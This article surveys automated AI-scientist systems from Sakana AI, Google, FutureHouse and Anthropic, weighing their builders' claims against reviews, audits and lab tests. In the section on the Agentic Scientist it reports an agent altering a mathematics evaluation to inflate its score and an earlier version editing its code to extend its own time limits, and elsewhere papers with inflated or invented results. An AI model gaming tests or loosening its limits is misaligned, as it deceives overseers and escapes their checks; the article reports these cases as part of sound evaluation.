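# Builders of automated AI scientists and their claims about replacing human researchers

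## What the builders claim about human researchers

An AI scientist is a software system that carries out several stages of scientific research, from hypothesis to analysis or finished paper, with limited human direction. Several companies and laboratories have built such systems since 2024. All of them run on language models, which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to write text and computer code. To do research, a language model has to work as an agent, which means that it receives a task and tools, such as a literature database or a program for running code, and works through many steps by itself. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says an agent, unlike a question-answering chatbot, can break a goal into steps, run several processes in parallel and correct errors as it goes.

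Research in this scheme has roughly six stages. The system proposes an idea, checks whether it is already in the literature, runs an experiment, analyses the data, writes a paper and reviews it. The sciences differ most at the experiment stage. In machine learning, an experiment is a computer program, so an agent can write and run it unaided. In biology or chemistry, somebody has to handle cells or compounds in a physical experiment, called a wet-lab test. Some companies want to automate this too, in an autonomous laboratory where software chooses the experiments, robots perform them and the results guide the next round.

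End-to-end automation covers every stage of a study, from choosing the idea to writing the paper. The usual alternative keeps a scientist in the loop to set the goal, choose among the outputs or approve steps along the way. In practice the two overlap, because even a system that runs from idea to paper without interruption may produce many papers from which its builders pick a few. This filtering is easy to overlook because it happens after the system has finished.

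### The builders

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built The AI Scientist, which writes papers in machine learning. Google DeepMind built Co-Scientist, a group of agents that proposes hypotheses, so far mostly in biomedicine. Sam Rodriques and Andrew White founded FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, in 2023. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, has provided most of its money. FutureHouse built Robin, a system for experimental biology, and in November 2025 spun out a company, Edison Scientific, to sell its technology. Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs are American start-ups that combine AI models with autonomous laboratories.

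These builders do not agree on what would count as success. FutureHouse describes the field in layers. At the bottom are tools, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. Above them are assistants, agents that perform one specific task, such as finding every published example of something. Next is the AI scientist, whose core is a loop in which it models how some part of the world works, derives hypotheses from the model, and revises the model when new data arrive. At the top is a human who supplies the "quest", such as working out how the brain functions. FutureHouse will consider the AI scientist built when a person can give it a quest and it generates hypotheses, runs experiments, analyses the data and writes the paper. Under this definition, a person would still choose what to investigate even if FutureHouse fully succeeded.

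### Three separate claims

Announcements about AI scientists tend to conflate three claims: that a system can complete a study alone, that it saves researchers time, and that it makes researchers unnecessary. Each claim needs its own evidence.

To show that a system completes studies alone, its builders would have to publish a full account of what people did, including who picked the question and how many failed runs they threw away. Outside experts would then have to judge the output. State of AI, an investor-run annual report, sets a demanding version of this test. An agent would have to pick a hypothesis worth testing, identify the relevant evidence, carry out or supervise the experiment, continue after negative results, and produce work that other researchers respect.

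The claim about time needs a comparison, ideally between similar teams doing similar work with and without the system. The comparison should cover the whole project, including the time people spend checking the output. If data analysis takes up a fifth of a project, software that analyses data instantly shortens the project by a fifth at most.

Replacement is the hardest of the three claims to establish. A system that completes a study without help might do it badly, or only in fields where experiments are cheap. A system that saves a lot of time might lead a laboratory to take on more projects with the same staff. To show that they can replace scientists, AI systems would have to run research programmes for years without them, pick problems that turn out to matter, catch their own mistakes, and do about as well as programmes with scientists.

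### What the builders have said

Sakana AI has made the broadest claims about autonomy. Its paper *The AI Scientist* (2024) presented what it called the first comprehensive framework for "fully automatic scientific discovery". In the launch post that August, Sakana AI looked forward to "a fully AI-driven scientific ecosystem" with AI systems as researchers and reviewers, and entire AI conferences. But the company did not believe that the human scientist's role would be "diminished", and expected it to "move up the food chain". It did not say what scientists would do once software also reviewed papers and ran conferences. It also left open whether such systems could ever come up with an idea as important as the artificial neural network.

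By 2026 the builders sounded more confident. When the journal *Nature* published a paper on the system, Sakana AI announced an era in which discovery "is no longer a solely human pursuit", and argued that once an AI capability begins to work, it tends to become superhuman "surprisingly soon". In the same announcement, it called the agents "tireless companions" and conceded that their ideas were sometimes naive. The Vector Institute, a Canadian partner in the project, wrote more bluntly in its own account, *The AI Scientist*, that the system could not yet consistently produce work good enough for a workshop, a small event attached to a conference, with a lower bar for acceptance.

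Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and a lead author of the *Nature* paper, has made the most far-reaching claim. In UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, he predicted "entire scientific communities of AI agents" that would build on their own earlier findings in a process of "endless scientific discovery". He presented human scientific communities as the model for this process but gave them no part in it.

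FutureHouse's founders, Rodriques and White (2025), recalled in *Announcing Edison Scientific* that in 2023 they had expected to need ten years to build agents capable of even semi-autonomous research. Two years later, they thought the goal "immediately within reach". FutureHouse speaks of pairing AI scientists with "exceptional human scientists", and also says that one researcher with its system can accomplish what used to take an entire team. It does not predict whether laboratories will use that gain to do more research or to employ fewer people, which would determine what happens to the rest of the team.

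Google's position is the most cautious. In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin together. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026), described both systems as designed to assist researchers, "not to replace them". Both teams emphasised that a scientist would always be in the loop. *Nature* also ran an accompanying editorial headlined "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". FutureHouse's mission is to automate science, but its flagship paper is about assisting scientists. These positions are consistent if the paper describes the present system and the mission describes a later one.

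The companies with robotic laboratories have grander names for the goal. Lila Sciences is building "Scientific Superintelligence" and says that its platform "executes the entire scientific method autonomously". The same web page promises that this superintelligence is "in service of" its customers' own scientists. Lila has a commercial reason to say this, since it sells to organisations that employ researchers. Periodic Labs stated in 2025 that its goal was "to create an AI scientist", in a launch announcement that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *AI Scientists in the Lab*. Its argument is more about experiments than staffing. The founders wrote that intelligence is not enough, because knowledge comes from finding that an idea agrees with reality, so an AI scientist needs a laboratory.

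### Anthropic and the disputed enzyme system

Larger AI companies now make similar claims. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, shifted its position within a few months. In February 2026 it told Fortune (2026) that agents might matter most in the unglamorous work between discoveries, such as annotating data. On 30 June Zubair Jandali, who heads its commercial work in healthcare and life sciences, recalled that in January the company had said Claude could help with research and development. He now said that "Claude can run the work". Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*, noted that at the January event the company's life sciences lead had advised customers against letting Claude cut them out of the loop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more guarded than Jandali. Asked whether AI would become a general scientific collaborator,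 he said that "we don't know for sure" and that he saw the beginnings of it.

On 23 September, Anthropic reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made a discovery in molecular biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". In viruses that infect bacteria, Claude had found a run of repeats beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The run looked similar to the odd repeats in bacterial DNA that first drew attention to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic named the arrangement ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

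*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. People wrote one brief asking for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, with one agent carrying out each task and another reviewing it. They recovered about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review. An agent found ART outside the main search, while examining raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It picked out the repeats, counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report.

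After that, people were much more involved. Anthropic's scientists did all the laboratory work and found that the cell makes a set of distinct short RNAs from the repeats. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does for the virus. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a blog report that compares Anthropic's documents, the technical report describes a second phase in which the human authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Amodei said Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

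One of the biologists' two objections concerned priority. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched its work. The team had studied the enzymes for four years and had not published. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the conversations to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and knew of no earlier publication describing ART. No public evidence settles the dispute. If Anthropic is right, its agents independently found something that specialists had needed years of interest in the field to notice, which is evidence of the agents' ability but weakens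 the claim that the finding was novel.

The other objection concerned what counts as a discovery. Lucas Harrington, a biologist whose critical post the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed, argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what the cluster does, which would make ART a lead rather than a discovery. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who reviewed the manuscript for Anthropic, gave a kinder but compatible assessment, calling the finding "genuinely intriguing" and saying it deserved further investigation. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, was more favourable and considered the work a major advance because the AI had done most of it on its own.

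MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) traced part of the anger to AI companies presenting their systems as discoverers rather than as instruments like a microscope. Some scientists find this incompatible with how research works, since new knowledge usually comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools. Anthropic's announcement is partly consistent with their view, since it also describes a way of doing biology in which agents work with people "in every step of the process". The episode is decent evidence that agents can narrow an enormous search unaided, but weak evidence that they can complete a study, because people set the question, reviewed the reports, steered the later analysis and ran every wet-lab test.

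### Where checking is fast

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted this kind of quarrel, arguing that experts would struggle to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI. There is less to argue about in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof line by line once someone has written it in a formal language, and a correct proof needs no laboratory to confirm it. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and AI has been solving several problems a month that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open decades ago, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. Critics of the Navier–Stokes result questioned whether it was the one mathematicians cared about most, and one complained that the models had used his work without credit, but they did not argue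 that the result was wrong.

Anthropic observes that most AI discoveries so far have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. The dispute about replacing researchers has therefore moved to sciences where testing a hypothesis can take months of laboratory work. The sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, thinks the barrier there is permanent. He grants that computers can make discoveries in a closed space, with clean data or fixed rules. He illustrates the limit with BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but did so from data that people had already arranged to fit those laws. Deciding what counts as data, he argues, requires belonging to a scientific community that can invent new language for what it did not foresee. The ART search is a partial counterexample,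 since an agent found a pattern in raw DNA that nobody had told it to look for, though it searched a database that biologists had assembled.

### Machines that design machines

Whether machines can replace human researchers matters for more than scientists' jobs. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could do the same, so the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. This argument requires a machine that can do all of the research. A machine that can do only most of it would speed up the work, but people would still have to do the rest for each new generation.

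The AI Scientist does research in machine learning, the field that produced it. Shengran Hu, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, told UBC Computer Science that the system "could improve itself" by using its discoveries to become better at making further ones. Sakana AI's Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, which dates from June 2026, pursues AI that builds AI. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and humans supervised the work. AI experiments run on computers and don't need a wet lab, so if software replaces researchers, those who build AI may be among the first.

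## Sakana AI's AI Scientist: papers in machine learning

Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, works only in machine learning, where it can run its own experiments. It has had three versions. The first, from 2024, edits code that people have written for it, and the second, from 2025, writes its own. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes both. A longer version with the supplement, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), gives most of the detail about what people did. The third version, the Agentic Scientist, dates from October 2026.

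### From idea to paper

The first two versions begin by building an archive of ideas. A language model proposes research directions within a subfield that the user names, each with a title, a hypothesis and an experimental plan. In the 2024 version, the model also rates each idea out of 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards ideas that closely resemble published work. Most ideas are modest. One run concerned grokking, in which a neural network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. People supplied the seed idea of varying how many examples the network processes at once, and the model's first additions were to vary the network's size and training algorithm.

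In the 2024 version, people write a code template that trains a small model on a standard dataset, such as the works of Shakespeare. The system plans up to five experiments and runs them in order, using Aider, an open-source coding assistant, to edit the template. When a run crashes, Aider reads the error message and tries to fix the code, up to four times per experiment. A paper cost about $10 to $15. The best model tested, Claude Sonnet 3.5, started with about 50 ideas on each of three topics and produced between 19 and 37 finished papers per topic.

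The 2025 version needs no template. It works in four stages: building a working prototype, tuning settings such as the learning rate, running the main experiments, and running ablation studies, which remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. Within each stage, the system searches a tree in which every node is one attempt, with its own plan, script and results. If the script crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it runs, a model that can read images inspects the plots and may still fail the node for a defect such as missing labels. The system then extends several nodes at once, debugging some of the buggy ones and refining the most promising working ones. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from there.

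Both versions write the paper by filling in a conference template from their notes and plots, while searching the literature for work to cite. The 2025 version takes between a few hours and 15 hours per paper. The papers tend to make their results sound better than they are. One paper by the 2024 version reported a "3.3% improvement" on a measure of error that had risen from 0.090 to 0.093.

### The workshop test

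With the organisers' consent, Sakana AI submitted three manuscripts written by the 2025 version to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop was about ideas in deep learning that had not worked as hoped, and it reviewed 43 papers in all. The human reviewers knew that an AI system had written some of the papers, but not which ones.

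One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would probably have accepted it, but Sakana AI withdrew it because the company had agreed beforehand to withdraw all three. The other two did not qualify for acceptance. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team's researchers also reviewed the three papers and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

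The successful paper tested whether a network gets better at combining familiar pieces into new expressions if training penalises large jumps between its representations of successive inputs. On artificial arithmetic problems, the penalty did not improve performance and sometimes reduced it. The team examined the code and found that about 57% of the test problems also appeared in the training data, which makes the results less reliable. They also found the description of the penalty so unclear that readers might think it applied to the network's internal states. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described it that way. One of the reviewers who gave the paper a 6 chose a confidence rating that meant they had quite likely not understood central parts of it.

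Nobody edited the papers, but people chose among the outputs at every stage. They picked three of the system's 161 ideas, then three of 30 experimental attempts and three of 37 write-ups. They looked for ideas that suited the workshop and that current models could carry out, code that ran and tested the hypothesis, and clean formatting. For one paper, on detecting crop pests, they also supplied the dataset and reworded the prompt to steer the ideas towards practical uses.

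Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering the same three papers would still have existed, among many worse ones and at a higher total cost. But somebody would still have had to find them, and checking whether code tests the intended hypothesis is skilled scientific work. The experiment shows that the system can write a paper that passes a lenient review without human edits to the text. It is weaker evidence that the system can complete a study alone, because only one of the three papers passed, at one venue, after people had discarded most of the output.

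### How good is the automated reviewer?

A reliable automated reviewer could do some of this sorting. Sakana AI's Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI. It reads the text of a paper, writes five independent reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading conference, and merges them into a decision. Lu and colleagues say it performs on par with human reviewers.

They tested the automated reviewer on papers for which ICLR had published its decisions. For comparison with humans, they used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees separately judged the same papers. They treated one committee's decisions as correct and scored the other against them. The main measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of good papers a reviewer accepts and the share of bad papers it rejects. Guessing gives about 0.5. On papers from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen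 in training, the automated reviewer scored 0.66, the same as the humans.

The errors behind the two figures are opposite. The machine accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected and rejected 17% of those it should have accepted. For the human committees the figures were 17% and 52%. Suppose that a conference receives 100 papers and 32 deserve acceptance, in line with ICLR's acceptance rate:

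| | Automated Reviewer | Human committee |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving papers accepted, out of 32 | 26.6 | 15.4 |
| Undeserving papers accepted, out of 68 | 35.4 | 11.6 |
| Share of acceptances that are deserved | 43% | 57% |

The machine would accept about 62 papers, most of them undeserving, while the humans would accept about 27, most of them deserving. The humans would also reject half of the good papers. A reviewer with the machine's errors is therefore bad at screening out large numbers of weak papers, which is what a system that writes papers for $15 each most needs. This leniency depends partly on the prompt. In a smaller test, an instruction to reject when in doubt cut wrongful acceptances from 45% to 18% but raised wrongful rejections from 15% to 41%, and Sakana AI kept the lenient prompt.

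Lu and colleagues caution that the comparison is not exact, because the machine and the humans judged different pools of papers. This matters most for their claim that the machine beats humans on the F1 score, which combines the share of acceptances that are right with the share of good papers that are accepted. The machine scored 0.67 on the 2025 papers and the humans 0.49. But ICLR had accepted about 44% of the papers the machine judged, against 27% in the human experiment, and a higher share makes a high score easier to get. A reviewer that accepted everything would have scored 0.61 on the first pool and 0.42 on the second, so the machine and the humans beat that baseline by about the same margin.

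One of the main findings in the *Nature* paper depends on this reviewer. Lu and colleagues had a series of language models write papers and found that o4-mini gave higher scores to papers by newer models. They infer that future versions will be much more capable. Each point on their graph averages three or six papers. The higher scores could reflect better research, better presentation, or both, and a reviewer that reads only the finished text cannot easily separate them.

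Other studies give mixed evidence on the reliability of automated scores. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) collected ratings of AI-generated ideas from 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) compared the reviewer's scores with measured performance in 70 research runs and found a moderate correlation of 0.44. The scores carry some information about substance, so the upward trend is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

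### What outsiders found

In February 2025, Beel, Kan and Baumgart published an independent test of the 2024 version, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They wrote a template for a simple film-recommendation program and asked the system for ways to save energy. It labelled all 12 ideas as novel, including the two that the researchers had supplied and knew to be old. The experiments for five ideas failed to run because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

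One failed experiment concerned e-fold cross-validation, which saves energy by testing a model on fewer slices of the data than usual. The system's plan called for trying two, three, four and five slices, but it used two every time and never reran the ordinary method for comparison. The results made e-fold look more accurate than the ordinary method, which is impossible by design. Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, though they thought it remarkable that each needed only $6 and about 3.5 hours of human work. They also tested the system's automated reviewer, in its version at the time, on ten human papers. It rejected nine, including four that human reviewers had accepted, whereas its successor accepts too many.

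These results describe software built on a model from May 2024, and much has improved since. Later audits have focused on whether a paper matches the code and sources behind it. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) reports Google's audit of 75 papers by five systems, including the 2025 version of The AI Scientist. Google reran the code to see whether it reproduced the reported scores, checked that it solved the task instead of exploiting the scoring, looked up every reference, and had language models compare the described method with the code. In the rival systems' papers, up to 21% of references were to papers that do not exist. Some papers described elaborate algorithms when the code implemented a simple rule of thumb.

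Google did not say which rival had the 21%, so the figure should not count against Sakana AI in particular. The audit also promoted Google's own system, which came first on all four checks and had no invented references. That system retrieves every reference from a database instead of having a model recall it, which suggests that better engineering can fix this fault. But invented references are easy to detect, and a paper can pass all four checks without containing a worthwhile idea.

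*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 review of the field, reports a more direct comparison with human researchers. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than any in the *Nature* paper, received the same starting point as two human teams preparing conference papers on open problems. It had six days, a computing budget and no scientific help. According to the review, the agent did a lot of engineering work, but neither of its two papers made real progress on its problem, and experts rejected both.

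The largest study so far is *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors released on 19 November 2026, according to Torres (2026), in *No. 036*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents wrote 936 studies in 35 "laboratories", each a group of agents with human operators. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, explains that the operators supplied the machines and money and chose the topics, but were meant to leave all coding, debugging and editing to the agents. Most of the experiments trained or probed small language models.

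Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans but introduced far fewer new concepts. In a blind comparison of 202 agent studies with matched human preprints, the agents scored about two points higher out of ten for rigour. But their overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured procedure for replicating results, and papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. Two Gemini models that read only text rated the papers. In the same study, all 21 text-only judges that the researchers checked failed a simple test involving scrambled text.

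To compare how often agents and humans introduce new concepts, the researchers examined 125 agent studies and 166 human papers on continual learning, the problem of teaching a network new things without erasing old ones. They found that 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 20% of the agent studies. This probably overstates the gap, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour novelty, while the agent studies had not been selected in this way. In the blind comparison with ordinary preprints, the human work scored only 0.39 points higher on novelty.

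The agents were better at checking work when they ran the code. In a journal that one laboratory's agents founded, referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When an agent turned 156 major criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion. Sakana AI's reviewer also reads only the text, and the company's researchers found the overlap in the workshop paper by reading the code. According to Maier, the agents were much less reliable at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% described the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed.

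### The Agentic Scientist

The latest version of Sakana AI's AI Scientist uses general-purpose coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Several run in parallel and share their findings. In each round, one agent writes a hypothesis, a plan and a list of criteria without changing the code, and another carries out the experiment and checks it against the criteria. Other agents run comparisons and ablations on the best result, and the system writes a paper that links each claim to its evidence.

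A development version of the system helped to produce a paper on error diffusion, an old alternative to the standard way of training neural networks. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a talk. The reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject. People chose the topic, the starting point and the benchmarks, and set rules for what counted as a valid solution. The system found a way within those rules to extend the method from two categories to many, and reached 96.7% accuracy on a standard test of handwritten digits. People then moved the work to robot control and games, and the system adapted the method.

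The researchers also checked the code, results and references before submitting. They changed a claim that the method "significantly exceeds" the standard one to say that the two perform on par. Their insertions before submission came to 17.5% of the draft's length, and after acceptance they added a further 32.8% in response to the reviewers. Lange and colleagues stress that human researchers produced the paper using the system as a tool. The paper is decent evidence that the system is useful to experts, but without a comparison project it does not show how much time they saved. It also does not extend the workshop result, because nobody had edited the text in that test.

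The system also worked on several problems by itself. In one, it started from the paper and code for a method that turns a document into a small update to a language model's weights. Long documents produce several updates, which interfere with one another. The system found that choosing among the updates based on the question raised accuracy on an artificial retrieval task to 98.0%, compared with at most 51.7% for approaches that ignored the question. In another, it designed an optimisation algorithm that matched or beat a widely used one on five of seven robot-control tasks that were not used in the search. These are real technical results, but no outside reviewers have assessed the papers.

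A third problem, improving the training of a language model for mathematics, showed that people still need to check the agent's work. In two of three runs with one combination of model and software, the agent changed how the test worked, for example by letting the mathematics model take a majority vote over several answers instead of giving one. This raised the score without improving the training. The automatic checks missed it, and the researchers found it only by auditing the runs by hand. The 2024 version had already tried to edit its code to extend its own time limits.

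In the legitimate runs, the gains on this problem came from combining techniques that other researchers had already published. Lange and colleagues write that fully autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius" and tend to pursue small, nearby improvements. In at least one exception, The AI Scientist proposed an idea very similar to one that a human team later published to acclaim, though the humans carried it out better. For now, Sakana AI recommends using autonomous runs to screen many directions cheaply and having people develop the most promising ones.

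## Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin: hypotheses in biology

Testing many ideas is harder in biology, where a wet-lab test can take weeks and costs far more than proposing another idea. A system that proposes biological hypotheses therefore has to pick out the few worth testing. Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, whose *Nature* papers appeared on 19 May 2026, both read the literature, propose candidates and compare them in pairs. Co-Scientist produces a ranked list of proposals, while Robin also analyses the experimental data and uses the results to propose the next round.

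### Co-Scientist's tournament

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language and any constraints, such as the techniques the laboratory can use. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced the system, describes six specialised agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. The generation agent reads papers and proposes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts. The reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer, discarding obviously flawed ideas, searching the literature to see whether the rest are new, and breaking them into assumptions that it checks separately. The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, and the ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs in a tournament.

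The evolution agent then combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses, and the new versions compete against the originals. The meta-review agent identifies recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. Along the way, the scientist can contribute ideas, review the system's proposals or change the goal.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system from competitive chess. Every hypothesis starts with 1,200 points. In each match, a language model compares two hypotheses and picks a winner, which takes points from the loser. Under the standard formula, a hypothesis with a lead of D points should win this share of its matches:

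E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a 200-point lead, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so the expected win rate is 1/1.32, or about 76%. An upset changes ratings more than an expected result does. If a chess game can move a rating by at most 32 points, this favourite gains about 8 for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

In Co-Scientist's tournament, the language model that wrote the hypotheses also decides which ones win, whereas the rules decide a chess game. A 76% win rate means that the model will probably choose one hypothesis over another, not that the hypothesis has a 76% chance of being true. One hypothesis will finish first even if all of them are false. The system also writes later hypotheses in response to the model's earlier criticisms, so their ratings could rise without the ideas getting any closer to the truth. Sakana AI's system also grades its own output, using an automated reviewer.

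Gottweis and colleagues ran Co-Scientist on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and found that answers with higher ratings were more often correct. The top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that the current system spends most of its computing power on checking hypotheses against papers and databases. But GPQA questions have known answers, and a model that can recognise a correct answer to an exam question may not be able to do so for an open question.

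To test Co-Scientist on open questions, Google asked seven biomedical researchers to write 15 research goals and give their best guesses at the answers. Co-Scientist's hypotheses earned higher Elo ratings than the experts' guesses, but these ratings came from Co-Scientist's own tournament. Gottweis and colleagues warn that high ratings may reflect qualities other than accuracy.

The experts then judged the output for 11 of the goals. They rated Co-Scientist's hypotheses an average of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, higher than those of three ordinary language models. They also ranked the four systems from first to fourth, and Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36. The average across all four systems must be 2.5 if there are no ties, so this is a very small lead on 11 goals. Gottweis and colleagues say that reliable conclusions would need larger studies.

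### Leukaemia and liver fibrosis

Google first tested Co-Scientist in the laboratory by looking for existing drugs that could be repurposed to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of the system's 30 top-ranked candidates whose mechanisms looked relevant. They did not exclude drugs that other researchers had already studied for the disease. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. The most potent, the melanoma drug binimetinib, halved survival in one test at a concentration of only 7 nanomolar.

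Google then asked for drugs with no previous evidence against this leukaemia. The experts took the top three on the list that met this condition, and one of them, KIRA6, worked in three leukaemia cell lines. Co-Scientist's own review rated the idea's novelty as moderate, because researchers had already explored KIRA6's target in this leukaemia, though not with this compound. According to Nature Asia, the published paper also covers drug combinations.

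These are real hits, but it is hard to know how impressive they are. Many cancer drugs kill cancer cells in a dish, and nobody tested a comparison group of drugs that oncologists had picked without the system. The oncologists' selection may also have raised the success rate. Gottweis and colleagues describe the experiments as an early check before animal studies and clinical trials. In a related exercise, six oncologists gave high marks to 78 of the system's proposals for cancer drugs, but another oncologist had already removed the implausible ones.

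The liver fibrosis study included a tiny comparison of this kind. Fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue, and it has few treatments. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how the disease might depend on epigenomic changes, which affect how cells use their genes without altering the DNA sequence. It suggested blocking three kinds of protein. Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who led the work with colleagues at Google, chose two others from his reading of the literature. The team tested drugs against all five in organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown from human stem cells.

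Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets prevented scarring without poisoning the cells. The drug against the third did not work and was toxic, and neither of Peltz's two choices reduced scarring. This favours Co-Scientist, but if only two of the five targets could work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time. People had also narrowed the search to epigenomic changes before the system began.

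One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer. It reversed 91% of the changes that the scarring signal caused in how the cells packed their DNA. Three drugs that the laboratory already knew to work against fibrosis performed well in the same organoids. It is also unclear how new Co-Scientist's suggestions were. Gottweis and colleagues describe the targets as "novel" but also as grounded in preclinical evidence, which suggests that the system picked up leads from earlier research.

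### The gene-transfer test

Co-Scientist's best-known result was an answer scientists already had. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, study how bacteria exchange genes, including genes for antibiotic resistance. Some of these genes travel on phage-inducible chromosomal islands, stretches of DNA in a bacterium's chromosome. As *Phage-mediated horizontal gene transfer and its implications for the human gut microbiome* explains, the islands spread by exploiting phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A typical island packs its DNA into the protein shell of a phage multiplying in the same cell.

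One group of islands makes its own shells. Nearly identical members of this group are found in many species of bacteria, and the Imperial team wanted to know how they got there. A phage attaches to a bacterium with its tail, and a given tail usually fits only certain bacteria. After years of experiments, the team found that the islands' shells can attach to tails from different phages, which lets the islands enter different species. The team had not yet published this finding when Google offered it the chance to try Co-Scientist.

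Levey reports in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that Penadés and Costa asked the system a question they had already answered because they realised a new hypothesis could take years to check. Two days later, the system had ranked the mechanism they had found first among its hypotheses. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) describes the comparison and reports that some of the other four leading hypotheses had opened new lines of research in the team's laboratories.

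Critics objected that Co-Scientist already had access to most of the answer, including the team's 2023 paper on how these islands steal phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought an island could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also use tails floating outside the cell. The system therefore had less to work out than early accounts implied, and it may have succeeded partly because it did not rely on the assumption that had held the researchers back.

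Penadés accepted the point about the sources. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told New Scientist, and the system had put them together. This is a reasonable defence. Scientists also get ideas by combining published findings, and the experts in this field had not made the connection from their own paper. The additional hypotheses may be better evidence of originality, because the team did not already know whether they were right, but so far they have led to a new line of research rather than a result.

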